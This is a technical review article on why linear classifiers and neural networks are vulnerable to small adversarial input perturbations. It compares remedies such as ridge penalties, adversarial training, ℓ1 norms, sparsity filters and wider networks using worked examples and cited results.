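By concentration of measure, a function with slope at most L typically varies by only about L/√d over such inputs. The chance that it fits the noise in one label is therefore roughly e^(−d/L²), and the chance that it does so for all n labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly e^p substantially different functions, so one of them is likely to fit all the labels only if p is at least nd/L². This rearranges to the formula L ≥ √(nd/p).

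A linear classifier applied directly to the inputs has p = d, so its slope must be at least about √n. For random labels and d much larger than n, the minimum-norm weights are close to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and the length of that sum is √n. With 100 examples, the slope is 10 and the training points lie 0.1 from the boundary. A feature map with more than d features could allow a gentler slope.

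The law gives only a minimum slope, so it does not imply that training a larger model will produce a smooth function. In the Fourier example with q = 1.5, a constant function would have fitted all the labels with zero slope, but the learned score fell from 1 to 0 within 0.00022 of each training input, a slope of about 4,500.

A classifier's steepest slope, its Lipschitz constant, does not determine how many inputs are vulnerable. A correctly classified input with score s is safe from any perturbation shorter than |s| divided by this constant, but it may also be safe from much larger ones. With the gentler weighting of the waves, the Fourier classifier's score still falls from 1 to 0.07 within 0.0004 of a training input, a slope of more than 2,000, yet no attack on the classifier can succeed. Narang and colleagues noted that a function that is steep in only one place may be vulnerable only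 there. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, which is why Ribeiro and Schön could bound the error under attack both above and below. They note that for nonlinear models the Lipschitz constant gives only the upper bound.

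## Which changes in training make a linear classifier harder to fool?

With the features fixed, a trainer can choose how closely to fit the labels, which examples to train on, which norm of the weights to penalise, and how to scale or filter the input. The two-class example with 100 training examples, 10,000 features and q = 1.25 is a useful test case. Its minimum-norm interpolator leaves typical new examples at a consistent ℓ2 distance of 3.2. An ℓ∞ attacker needs to change each noise feature by only 0.04, even though each has a standard deviation of 1.

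### Stopping short of an exact fit

Ridge regression minimises the average squared training error plus λ times the squared length of the weights. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution becomes the minimum-norm interpolator. Donhauser and colleagues asked whether a positive λ improves robustness even when the training values contain no noise.

In their regression model, the features are independent and normal with variance 1, and the target is w⋆·x, where w⋆ has length 1. The attacker makes consistent ℓ2 perturbations of size up to ε. Let E be the average squared error without an attack, and let w⊥ be the part of the learned weights perpendicular to w⋆. The average squared error under attack is then

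E + 2ε√(2/π) · √E · ‖w⊥‖ + ε²‖w⊥‖².

Increasing λ shrinks both w⊥ and the useful part of the weights. Without an attack, shrinking the useful part does more harm than shrinking w⊥ does good, so the best λ is zero. An attack makes w⊥ more harmful, so the best λ becomes positive. The table shows results from their formulas for large data sets at ε = 0.4, the perturbation limit they used, with values of λ close to the best ones.

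| Features per example | λ | Survival | E | Error under attack | Angle to w⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 45° |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 45.5° |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 60° |
| 4 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 61° |
| Always predicting zero | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |

The benefit is small. With four features per example, the interpolator does worse under attack than a model that ignores its input, and ridge regression does only slightly better than that model. The last column matters more for classification. The penalty shortens the weights but barely changes their direction, so a classifier that used the sign of the prediction would be no harder to fool.

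Ridge regression does change the direction when the training values are noisy. If the noise has variance 0.2 and there are 1.1 features per example, the same formulas give an angle of 58° for the interpolator and 39° for ridge regression at λ = 0.22. Similarly, fitting Tanay and Griffin's corrupted images less closely removed most of the tilt.

Without noise, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector may not make a classifier any harder to fool. In the Fourier model with evenly spaced inputs, ridge regression multiplies the learned function by a constant, so it still dips below zero in the same places. In the two-class example, ridge regression leaves the consistent distance at about 3.2 for any λ.

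### When the labels are noisy

An interpolator reproduces the noise in each label, and an attacker can exploit that by moving an input onto a training point. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* proves that no interpolating method can avoid this vulnerability when the number of input dimensions is fixed. One of its simulations used 80 noisy values of x³ − x for x between −2 and 2, with a noise variance of 0.5. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions.

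| Method | No attack | Input moved by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth local fit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same fit, altered at the training points to come within 0.91 of every label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same fit, altered to come within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local average that fits every label exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |

The first three methods have the same error without an attack because they differ only at the training points, which a random test input almost never hits but an attacker can target.

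More data made exact fitting worse. For the function x + cos 3x and an attack of size 0.1, going from 80 to 300 training points raised the exact fit's error from 1.2 to 2.2, while the smooth fit's error fell from 0.19 to 0.12. With more training points, the nearest badly mislabelled one is closer to the input under attack.

For the attack to do no extra damage in general, the theory requires a tolerance that grows like √(log n), the same rate as the largest of n normal errors. Stopping slightly short of an exact fit is not enough, because the tolerance must be large enough to leave even the worst labels unfitted.

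This mechanism depends on training points being close enough together for an attacker to move an input from one to another. In the two-class example, two inputs are typically about 141 apart, and the attacker can move an input by at most 3. The classifier in that example is fragile because of the direction of its weights, so the trainer has to change that direction.

### Adversarial training as a penalty

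Adversarial training replaces each training example with its worst perturbed version within a budget ε and fits those versions instead. Finding the worst version is usually a hard search, but for a linear model the dual norm gives its effect directly: y(w·x) falls by ε‖w‖∗. The logistic loss on the attacked example is therefore

log(1 + e^(−y w·x + ε‖w‖∗)).

For regression, the absolute error grows by ε‖w‖∗. Squaring it and averaging over the training set gives three terms:

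average squared error + 2ε‖w‖∗ · (average absolute error) + ε²‖w‖∗².

The last term penalizes the size of the weights, much as ridge regression does when the attack is ℓ2. The middle term has no counterpart in ridge regression. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that, because of this term, when features outnumber examples and the attack budget is below a threshold, adversarial training returns exactly the minimum-dual-norm interpolator. This is the model that fits the clean examples exactly with the smallest weights, as measured by the dual norm.

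If one of the interpolator's training errors grows from 0 to a small amount r, the weights can be shorter. Under ridge regression, the error adds only about r² to the loss, while the shorter weights reduce the penalty by an amount proportional to r, so allowing some error always lowers the total. Under adversarial training, the middle term makes the increase proportional to r as well. If that increase exceeds the reduction from shorter weights, the best solution has no training error.

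For ℓ2 attacks, the threshold is 1/(n × the largest |αᵢ|), where the αᵢ are the coefficients when the interpolator, scaled to length 1, is written as a weighted sum of the training inputs. With the single training example (2, 1) and label +1, the coefficient is 1/√5, so the threshold is √5, or about 2.24. Adversarial training gives the interpolator (0.4, 0.2) for any budget below the threshold and weights of zero for any budget above it. Ridge regression would shrink the weights smoothly from (0.4, 0.2) to zero.

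With more examples, a range of budgets can produce non-zero weights that don't fit the training data exactly, but exact fitting still ends at a definite non-zero budget. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, call this transition abrupt. They contrast it with ridge regression and the lasso (which penalises the ℓ1 norm), where the fit becomes exact only as the penalty approaches zero.

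In the two-class example, the threshold is around 9, so training with ℓ2 attacks almost three times as long as the typical consistent distance of 3.2 can still produce exactly the same fragile weights. The training examples lie 11.5 from the boundary, too far for attacks of length 9 to change how the classifier labels them.

Classification with the logistic loss has the same problem. An ℓ2 attack reduces every training point's distance to the boundary by the same amount, so it does not change which direction has the largest margin. Training that continues until it maximises the margin therefore ends at the ordinary maximum-margin direction for every attack budget below the maximum margin. Donhauser and colleagues also found in simulations that training on ℓ2 attacks left the robust error high, and that even the best ridge penalty hardly reduced it.

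### Attacks that remove small weights

Training on ℓ∞ attacks acts like an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, because the ℓ1 norm is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm. Such a penalty takes the same amount off each weight and sets the small ones to zero, whereas an ℓ2 penalty shrinks all weights in proportion.

Donhauser and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 examples and 8,000 features shows how much this can matter. One feature, x₁, determines the label, and every feature is normal with variance 1. Under a very strong ridge penalty, the scores are small and the logistic loss is nearly a straight line. Training then approximately minimises

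the average of −y(w·x) + ε‖w⊥‖₁,

plus the ridge penalty, if the attacks are consistent. Without the ε term, each weight would be proportional to the average of y times its feature over the training set. This average is about 0.80 for x₁. For an irrelevant feature, it is typically 0.03 in size and differs from zero only by chance. The 7,999 irrelevant weights are small individually, but together they are 3.5 times as long as the true one. The resulting classifier is 74° from the true weights, and consistent attacks with a step of 0.1 fool it practically always.

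The ε term moves each irrelevant weight towards zero by ε. With ε = 0.1, only about a dozen remain nonzero. The angle falls to about 3°, and the robust error falls to about 2%.

These figures are for the limit of a strong penalty. As Donhauser and colleagues weakened the penalty, the weights spread over more features, and the ratio of their ℓ1 norm to their ℓ2 norm closely tracked the robust error. Early stopping helped in the same way as a stronger penalty. When they trained on clean examples instead, the robust error was at its maximum whenever features outnumbered examples, and no ridge penalty reduced it.

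They also found that flipping some of the training labels could lower the robust error. With enough wrong labels, the classifier can't fit every attacked example, so training doesn't reach the maximum-margin solution. This is a poor remedy, since a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better.

### Which norm to penalise

A trainer can also choose the norm directly. In the two-class example, each feature has a total, which is the sum of its value times the label over the 100 training examples. The strong feature's total is 562, while the largest of the 9,999 noise totals is only about 40. If a weight vector fits every label exactly, the totals multiplied by their weights must sum to 100. A unit of weight adds 562 to this sum on the strong feature and at most about 40 on a noise feature, so the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm puts all its weight on the strong feature. Survival rises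 from 0.24 to 1, and no consistent attack remains. By Ribeiro and colleagues' theorem, least-squares training on ℓ∞ attacks reaches the same solution for any budget up to 5.6.

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated the exact errors of classifiers trained on attacked examples, for many combinations of attack norm and penalty norm. They assumed normally distributed inputs and a number of features proportional to the number of examples. Penalising the dual of the attack norm could substantially improve both robustness and ordinary accuracy. When data were scarce, the choice of penalty norm mattered more as the attacks grew.

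Even without an added penalty, each training algorithm favours some norm. Gradient descent, for example, favours ℓ2. The same paper credits earlier work by Tsilivis and colleagues with showing that, through this preference, the learning algorithm and the model's architecture affect the robustness of adversarially trained linear models.

Matching the penalty to the attack does not always help. Suppose that class membership shifts each of 10,000 features by 0.2, each feature has noise of variance 1, and an attacker can change every feature by 0.1. The ℓ1 norm is the dual norm for this attack, but with 100 training examples, the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator generally uses at most 100 features. Any classifier restricted to 100 features has a test error of at least 2.3% here, and a robust error of at least 16%. The minimum-ℓ2 interpolator trained on the same examples makes practically no mistakes,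 even under attack.

Minimizing the ℓ1 norm worked in the two-class example because the true rule used only one feature. The Fourier model supports this explanation. At q = 1.5, the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator puts all its weight on the constant feature and is therefore perfectly robust, even though the attacker changes the input rather than making an ℓ∞ attack on the features.

### Training against the wrong attacks

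Adversarial training can also make a classifier worse. Suppose each object's first feature is 0.5 or −0.5 and defines its class. The second feature is 5 or −5, and its sign matches the class for 80% of objects. Ordinary maximum-margin training produces a classifier with weights (2, 0), which classifies every object correctly and withstands every consistent attack.

In training examples attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, the first feature always points to the wrong class, because the attacker can move it from 0.5 to −0.1. The second feature barely changes, so training on these examples puts all the weight on it. The resulting classifier mislabels 20% of objects. Its robust error under consistent attacks is also 20%, compared with zero for ordinary training.

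The problem comes from the attacks used in training, which changed an object's true class but kept its old label. If real attackers can do the same, the second classifier is better, because the first would fail on every object. In experiments by Donhauser and colleagues, unrestricted attacks with a step of 0.1 could move about 8% of the training points across the true boundary. At that size, training with unrestricted attacks gave about the same robust error as training with consistent attacks.

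A large enough budget removes the signal completely. Ribeiro and colleagues give the threshold above which weights of zero are best for regression. For ℓ2 attacks, it is the length of the target-weighted sum of the training inputs, divided by the sum of the absolute target values. In the two-class example, this threshold is 11.5.

### Enlarging the likely features

The remedy in the signal-processing account is to enlarge the true feature before training. In the two-class example, multiplying the strong feature by 3 raises survival from 0.24 to 0.74. The consistent distance grows with the square of the multiplier, so an attacker who cannot change that feature needs a perturbation nine times as long.

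A trainer who knew the true feature could delete the others. More realistically, the trainer might know only that the true feature is among some 1,000 candidates. If the trainer multiplies all of these candidates by 10, survival again rises to about three-quarters, and the consistent distance rises from 3.2 to about 10.

If the true feature is not on the shortlist, the same step enlarges noise features, which then supply almost all of every training score. Survival drops to about 0.03, and the classifier gets 46% of new examples wrong. This problem doesn't show up in the training data, because the classifier still fits every label exactly.

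### Filtering the input

A trainer can also remove most of the attack before it reaches the classifier. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proposes a filter for inputs that can be described with few patterns, as many images can. The filter writes an input with N coordinates as a weighted sum of N fixed patterns and keeps only the K terms with the largest coefficients. If the original input needs only K patterns, the filter leaves it unchanged. A small perturbation spread over all N patterns loses everything outside the K that are kept.

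Without the filter, an ℓ∞ attack changes the score by an amount proportional to N. With the filter, the change is proportional to K if the attacker ignores the filter, so the attack's effect falls to about K/N of its unfiltered size. The proof assumes that the weights are independent random numbers, equally likely to be positive or negative. It also assumes that the attack does not change which K patterns the filter keeps, which holds if the smallest kept coefficient exceeds 2Mε, where M is the largest ℓ1 norm of any pattern.

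An attacker who knows about the filter can concentrate on the patterns it keeps. How much this helps depends on how widely each pattern spreads over the input. The table uses N = 10,000, K = 200, weights of ±1 and a step of 0.01. Without the filter, this step would change the score by 100.

| Patterns | Change in score, attacker ignores the filter | Change in score, attacker knows the filter | Smallest kept coefficient must exceed |
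|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Separate groups of 16 coordinates | 2 | about 6 | 0.08 |
| Waves across all coordinates | 2 | about 11 | 2 |

With widespread patterns, the filter weakens an informed attack by a factor of roughly √(K/N) instead of K/N. Marzi and colleagues therefore prefer wavelets, which each cover a small part of an image. They prove that with such localised patterns, the reduction against an informed attacker is still K/N, apart from a factor that grows with a power of log N.

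They tested the filter on 3s and 7s from MNIST with a linear support vector machine. Each pixel ranged from −1 to 1, and the attack changed it by 0.25. Without the filter, the attack reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 0%. They then used a filter that kept 2% of the coefficients and retrained the classifier on filtered images. Accuracy was 98.6% without an attack, 97.3% when the attacker ignored the filter and 94.6% when the attacker took it into account. The filter did not reduce accuracy on unattacked images here, although keeping too few coefficients would eventually distort the digits.

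The 94.6% is not a guarantee. The informed attack targeted the patterns that the filter kept for the original image. When the filter kept more patterns, this attack did less damage than the uninformed one because the set of kept patterns had changed. Marzi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily do better in those cases by working in steps. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018), a longer follow-up, reports that many earlier filters had worked only by hiding the gradients that attackers use, and that later attacks defeated those filters but not its own defence.

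The benefit can also disappear because trained weights are not random. If the weight vector is a combination of the K patterns that make up an input, the filter lets the most damaging part of the attack through unchanged.

In the two-class example, a filter that keeps only the largest feature protects against many tiny changes but makes a single larger change more effective. The strong feature has size 5.6 and the largest noise feature is usually about 4, so the filter nearly always keeps the right one. To fool the classifier, an attacker has to push a noise feature above 5.6 so that the filter keeps it instead. In an ℓ∞ attack, this requires a step of about 1.8, which is 45 times the step needed without the filter. But the attacker needs to change only one feature, so the ℓ2 distance is also about 1.8, compared with 3.2 without the filter.

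### Which account predicts which remedy

The table compares the remedies on the two-class example, using consistent attacks.

| Change in training | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ step | Account that predicts the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 0.04 | Both |
| Ridge penalty | 3.2 | 0.04 | Signal-processing: the penalty does not favour the true feature |
| Training on ℓ2 attacks, below the threshold | 3.2 | 0.04 | Geometric: the training margin is already as large as possible |
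| Smallest ℓ1 norm, or least-squares training on ℓ∞ attacks | No attack exists | No attack exists | Signal-processing: the weight no longer spreads over many features |
| Strong feature multiplied by 3 | 28 | 0.36 | Signal-processing: survival rises |
| 1,000 features multiplied by 10, including the strong one | about 10 | about 0.4 | Signal-processing: survival rises |
| Filter that keeps the largest feature | 1.8 | 1.8 | Neither: the filter makes the boundary nonlinear |

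The geometric account's remedy, a penalty on large weights, fails in this example because there are no outliers or wrong labels to ignore. The remedies that work here all use information that the 100 labels alone do not provide, such as that the true rule uses few features or that the true feature is on a shortlist.

Adversarial training has a further advantage when an attacker can change only the input to a feature map. The penalty formula no longer applies, so the trainer has to search for the worst input near each training point. In the Fourier example, the training inputs are 0.02 apart, so perturbations of up to 0.01 cover the whole range. Any classifier that labels all the attacked examples correctly makes no mistakes anywhere in that range. The input here is one-dimensional and 100 training points are enough to cover it, but the number of points needed grows exponentially with the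 dimension of the input space.

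## How far do these explanations apply to neural networks?

A neural network passes its input through several layers of adjustable weights, and the last layer is usually a linear classifier. Everything above about scores and margins therefore holds for that layer. But training also changes the earlier layers, which produce the features that the linear classifier receives.

### Networks with fixed features

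A neural network is a linear classifier on a fixed feature map if only its last layer is trained. Narang and colleagues' random sums of waves are one such model. Vilucchio and colleagues cite proofs that, for large problems, training a two-layer network with a frozen random first layer is equivalent to training a linear classifier in their model of hidden causes.

A very wide network behaves almost the same way even when all its layers are free to change. Suppose the score is the sum of the outputs of m hidden units, each multiplied by a weight of size about 1 and divided by √m. Shifting every weight by 1/√m in the right direction changes the score by about 1. With a million units, each weight has to move by only a thousandth of its size, so the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

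f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient here, taken with respect to the weights, acts as a fixed feature map, and the change in the weights acts as the weight vector. The dot product of two inputs' gradients is the neural tangent kernel, which gives this approximation its usual name. If the score starts at zero for every input, gradient descent on the square loss ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, as it does for any linear model.

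Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, used this approximation to study regression with noisy training values. For a true function with smoothness s and d input dimensions, they proved that the best achievable squared error under attacks of length r is, up to constant factors,

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The first term is the error caused by the attack. Even the true function would have this error, because its value changes as the input moves. The other term is the usual error from learning from n examples. With s = 2, d = 4 and r = 0.1, the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples, and beyond that, more data helps little.

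They also proved that a very wide network reaches this rate if training stops early enough. If training continues until the network fits the noise, the error under attack diverges. This error also diverges for the spiky kernels of Haas and colleagues, which can fit noisy data without harm only when there is no attacker. The proofs concern noisy values, so they do not cover the kind of fragility found in the Fourier model, where every label is correct.

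### Attacks that share a direction

An attacker who fools a linear classifier can reuse the same perturbation on other inputs of the same class. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for a two-layer network with random weights. If each input is attacked with one step along the gradient of the loss, and each perturbation is given the label of its input, then with high probability a single linear classifier labels all the perturbations correctly.

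The network in their proof has the score a·σ(Wx), where W and a are random and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. About half the hidden units are active for any one input, so the gradient of the score is Wᵀa with about half of the units left out, and it lies at about 45° to Wᵀa. Gradients at two unrelated inputs are about 60° apart, whereas in a linear classifier the angle would be zero. To change the score by the same amount, a perturbation along Wᵀa needs to be only about √2 times as long as one along the gradient at that input, provided the network stays nearly linear over that distance.

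These networks are also easy to fool. If the input has length √d, the score and the length of its gradient are both typically about 0.7, so the decision boundary is at a distance of about 1, the same as for a linear classifier on independent features with variance 1. But a random network has not learned to classify anything, so its fragility doesn't explain how an accurate network can be fragile.

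Zhang and colleagues extended the proof to networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. For other networks, they relied on experiments with the image-recognition network ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger learning rates, other attack methods and adversarial training made the perturbations harder to separate with a linear classifier, but they were still much easier to separate than the photographs.

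### When the network learns its features

Once training substantially changes the earlier layers, the features depend on the training data. The theorems on survival and contamination then no longer apply, because they assume that the features and their scales are fixed before training.

Feature learning could either increase or reduce a network's robustness. In the two-class example, a first layer that learned to amplify the strong feature would raise survival, just as enlarging that feature before training does. But if the layer amplified noise features that happened to fit the training labels, the classifier would become more fragile. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover feature learning.

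They did test a trained two-layer network with 256 hidden units on data from their model. The data had 1,000 hidden causes, between 1,000 and 16,000 input features, and two, three or four training examples per cause. They trained the network on clean examples, stopping early, then searched for consistent ℓ2 attacks no larger than 5% of the causes' typical length. Each search took 50 steps from each of five random starting points, and they averaged the results over ten runs.

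The robust error and the consistent boundary error rose as the number of features grew. The consistent robust error fell because the network made fewer ordinary mistakes. A linear classifier had shown a similar pattern. Even at eight features per example, the network did not show the reversal that Vilucchio and colleagues derive for extreme overparameterisation.

The experiment added input features, most of them pure noise, but kept the number of hidden units fixed, so it does not test the effect of a wider network. With 1,000 input features, the first layer already has 256,000 weights, at least 64 times the number of training examples. The true rule was also linear, which is unlikely for photographs.

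Their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images tested a linear classifier, not a trained neural network. The computed features behind the labels were 784 random waves, and the attacker changed the wave values instead of the pixels. The results therefore show that the theory can hold for data that are not normally distributed, but they do not show that it still holds when a network learns its own features.

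### Wider networks

Bubeck and Sellke's law limits how smooth a model can be for a given number of weights, but smoothness is a poor measure for a classifier, since doubling every score doubles the slope and changes no labels. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with "class stability", the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that if a classifier with p adjustable weights fits n noisy labels better than the best available rule would, its stability is at most of order

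√(p/(nd)),

for inputs of length about 1 in d dimensions, when p is at least n and d is large. With as many weights as examples, this is about 1/√d. For the limit to reach the length of the input, p has to be about nd.

The proof assumes that the inputs are spread out evenly enough for concentration of measure to apply. Under that assumption, a short distance to the boundary may be unavoidable. If the inputs are normally distributed with typical length 1, their average distance to a boundary that splits them in half can't exceed 0.8/√d, however many weights the network has. At d = 10,000, that is 0.8% of the input's length. The law can therefore make a practical difference only when the data form separate clusters, and von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to that case.

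In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability and test accuracy both rose with network width. Measures based on the size of the weights were mostly uninformative. The rise in stability seems to conflict with the rising boundary error in the two-layer network, but that experiment added input features at a fixed width and counted how many labels an attack of fixed size could flip instead of averaging distances.

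Vilucchio and colleagues cite a 2024 overview by Chen and colleagues for contradictory evidence on whether large networks are easier to attack. A network can gain weights by becoming wider or by receiving more inputs. These changes need not affect robustness in the same way, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples come from the data. In their view, images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks rely on these "non-robust features" because they improve accuracy.

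*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network would assign them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class and used them as training data. The resulting network classified ordinary images correctly, even though its training labels were wrong.

One of the linear examples above fits this proposal well. When class membership shifts each of d coordinates by 2/√d, every coordinate is useful, and an accurate classifier needs many of them. Such a classifier is fragile even without tilt or aliases. The geometric and signal-processing accounts instead attribute fragility to the weight a classifier puts on directions that are of little or no use for new data, so the experiment with mislabelled images might seem to count against both.

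A linear version shows why it need not. Suppose we give a very large number of new inputs random labels, then use the fragile classifier from the two-class example to attack each input towards its label. We then train a new classifier by averaging the attacked inputs, each multiplied by its label. The original inputs cancel out and the perturbations add up, so the new classifier's weights are parallel to the fragile classifier's. It therefore has the same 0.08% error rate on ordinary inputs, even though the fragility came from useless noise features. The perturbations carry information about the class because an unrestricted attack also changes the strong feature slightly.

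Consistent attacks leave the strong feature alone, so the new classifier would have weights only on noise and would be right half the time. But in the example with useful coordinates, attacks on those coordinates would produce a classifier with a 2.3% error rate, even if some other feature defined the true class. The experiment can therefore distinguish between the explanations only if the attacks are consistent, which is hard to check for photographs because nobody knows the true score.

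Zhang and colleagues' result also complicates the experiment, because it shows that perturbations encode, in an easily learned form, the label used to compute them. A network can therefore fit the mislabelled images by recognising the perturbations. This alone doesn't explain why the network also classifies unperturbed images correctly.

### Features that share directions

More recent explanations concern how networks store features. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with m outputs can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at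 once, but an attacker can activate many features together.

A small example shows how this creates fragility. Suppose an input lists the evidence x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ for four classes, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network that has to compress these four numbers into two places the classes at 90-degree intervals around a circle, with class 3 opposite class 1 and class 4 opposite class 2. The score for class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄.

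The input (1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1) belongs to class 1 and scores 0.9 for class 1 and 0.7 for class 2. Changing it to (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0) makes both scores 0.8, and any further change in the same direction flips the label. The attack is consistent because the first two numbers, which are the evidence for classes 1 and 2, have not changed. If the network's middle layer had four numbers instead of two, it could store the classes separately and this attack would fail.

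Choosing between classes 1 and 2 is a linear classification. The true weights are (1, −1, 0, 0), but the network uses (1, −1, −1, 1), which is tilted by 45° from them. The loss of signal is also the same as in the signal-processing account. The minimum-norm interpolator keeps only the part of the true weights that lies in the n directions of the training inputs, and a layer with m outputs keeps only the part that lies in m directions. If k classes are spread evenly over those m directions, about m/k of the signal survives, which is one-half here. The remedies differ, because the interpolator needs more training examples, while the network needs a layer with more outputs.

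*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied larger versions of this task. It proved that the best ℓ2 attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between the direction for that input's class and the difference between the two competing classes' directions. Attacks found by search had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This close match is expected for a linear network because it follows from the distance formula.

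When the network had as many dimensions as classes, which removed the superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack that preserved the true class. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed made the network less robust.

The experiments also suggest why an attack on one network often fools another. When the training data had little structure, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data made the networks arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

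### Superposition in image networks

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final classifier. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class's score and compared this with the change predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The comparison left out the original and target classes.

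| Images | Correlation, one dimension per five classes | Correlation, one dimension per class | Accuracy without attack, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 58.7%, 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 66.3%, 70.2% |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 67.1%, 89.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 | 55.5%, 58.8% |

Some of this pattern follows simply from the layer being narrow. The correlation is high when the attack moves the narrow layer's outputs nearly parallel to the difference between the two class directions. In two dimensions, a random movement that favours the target class has an average cosine of 0.64 with that difference, compared with 0.26 in ten dimensions. The correlations also describe only the form of an attack, so a network could have a high correlation and still withstand large perturbations.

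In their experiment without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers suggest that ordinary regularisation may inadvertently make networks vulnerable. That would be a problem for the geometric account, which recommends such penalties, but here too the correlations do not show that smaller attacks succeeded.

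Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them and became easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features, and interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones. Some robust networks withstood attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of features probably matters as well as their number.

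To test a large network, they used versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of various sizes. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's outputs using a few active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks. In the last stage of the network, strong attacks also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

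Gorton and Lewis could think of only one explanation for the better reconstruction, reduced superposition, but Ilyas and colleagues' proposal offers another. A network that stops using fragile patterns has fewer features to represent, so its outputs should be easier to reconstruct whether or not interference caused the fragility. Nobody in either study could change superposition in a large network while holding everything else fixed.

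Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. It isn't necessary, because the classifier in the two-class example is vulnerable even though every feature has its own dimension.

### Proof, experiment and analogy

The claims about networks rest on very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting noisy values makes a very wide network fragile, and stopping early prevents this | Proof | Regression with nearly fixed features |
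| One-step attacks share a direction | Proof for two-layer networks near their random start; experiments beyond that | The pattern weakens in networks trained in other ways |
| Too few dimensions can make a network fragile | Proof of the best attack in a linear network; experiments on its success | Image experiments measure the form of attacks |
| More input features raise the boundary error and lower the consistent robust error | Experiment on a two-layer network | Artificial data and fixed width |
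| Wider networks keep inputs farther from the boundary | Experiment | The related proof gives only an upper limit |
| Adversarial training reduces superposition | Experiment on small networks; indirect evidence from ResNet-18 | Other explanations fit the indirect evidence |
| Image networks are fragile because their boundaries tilt into directions of low variance | Analogy with linear classifiers | The true direction is unknown |
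| Image networks are fragile because training spreads the signal over aliases | Analogy with linear classifiers | Survival has no agreed definition for learned features |

The geometric and signal-processing accounts can explain the fragility of ordinary image networks only if the last two claims hold. In the linear examples, the true weights are known, so we can calculate the deviation angle and the survival. For photographs, we have no known true weights to compare with, and the features change during training. A network may well be nearly linear close to a given image, in which case the distance formula gives a good estimate of the smallest attack, but this doesn't explain why training put the boundary there.
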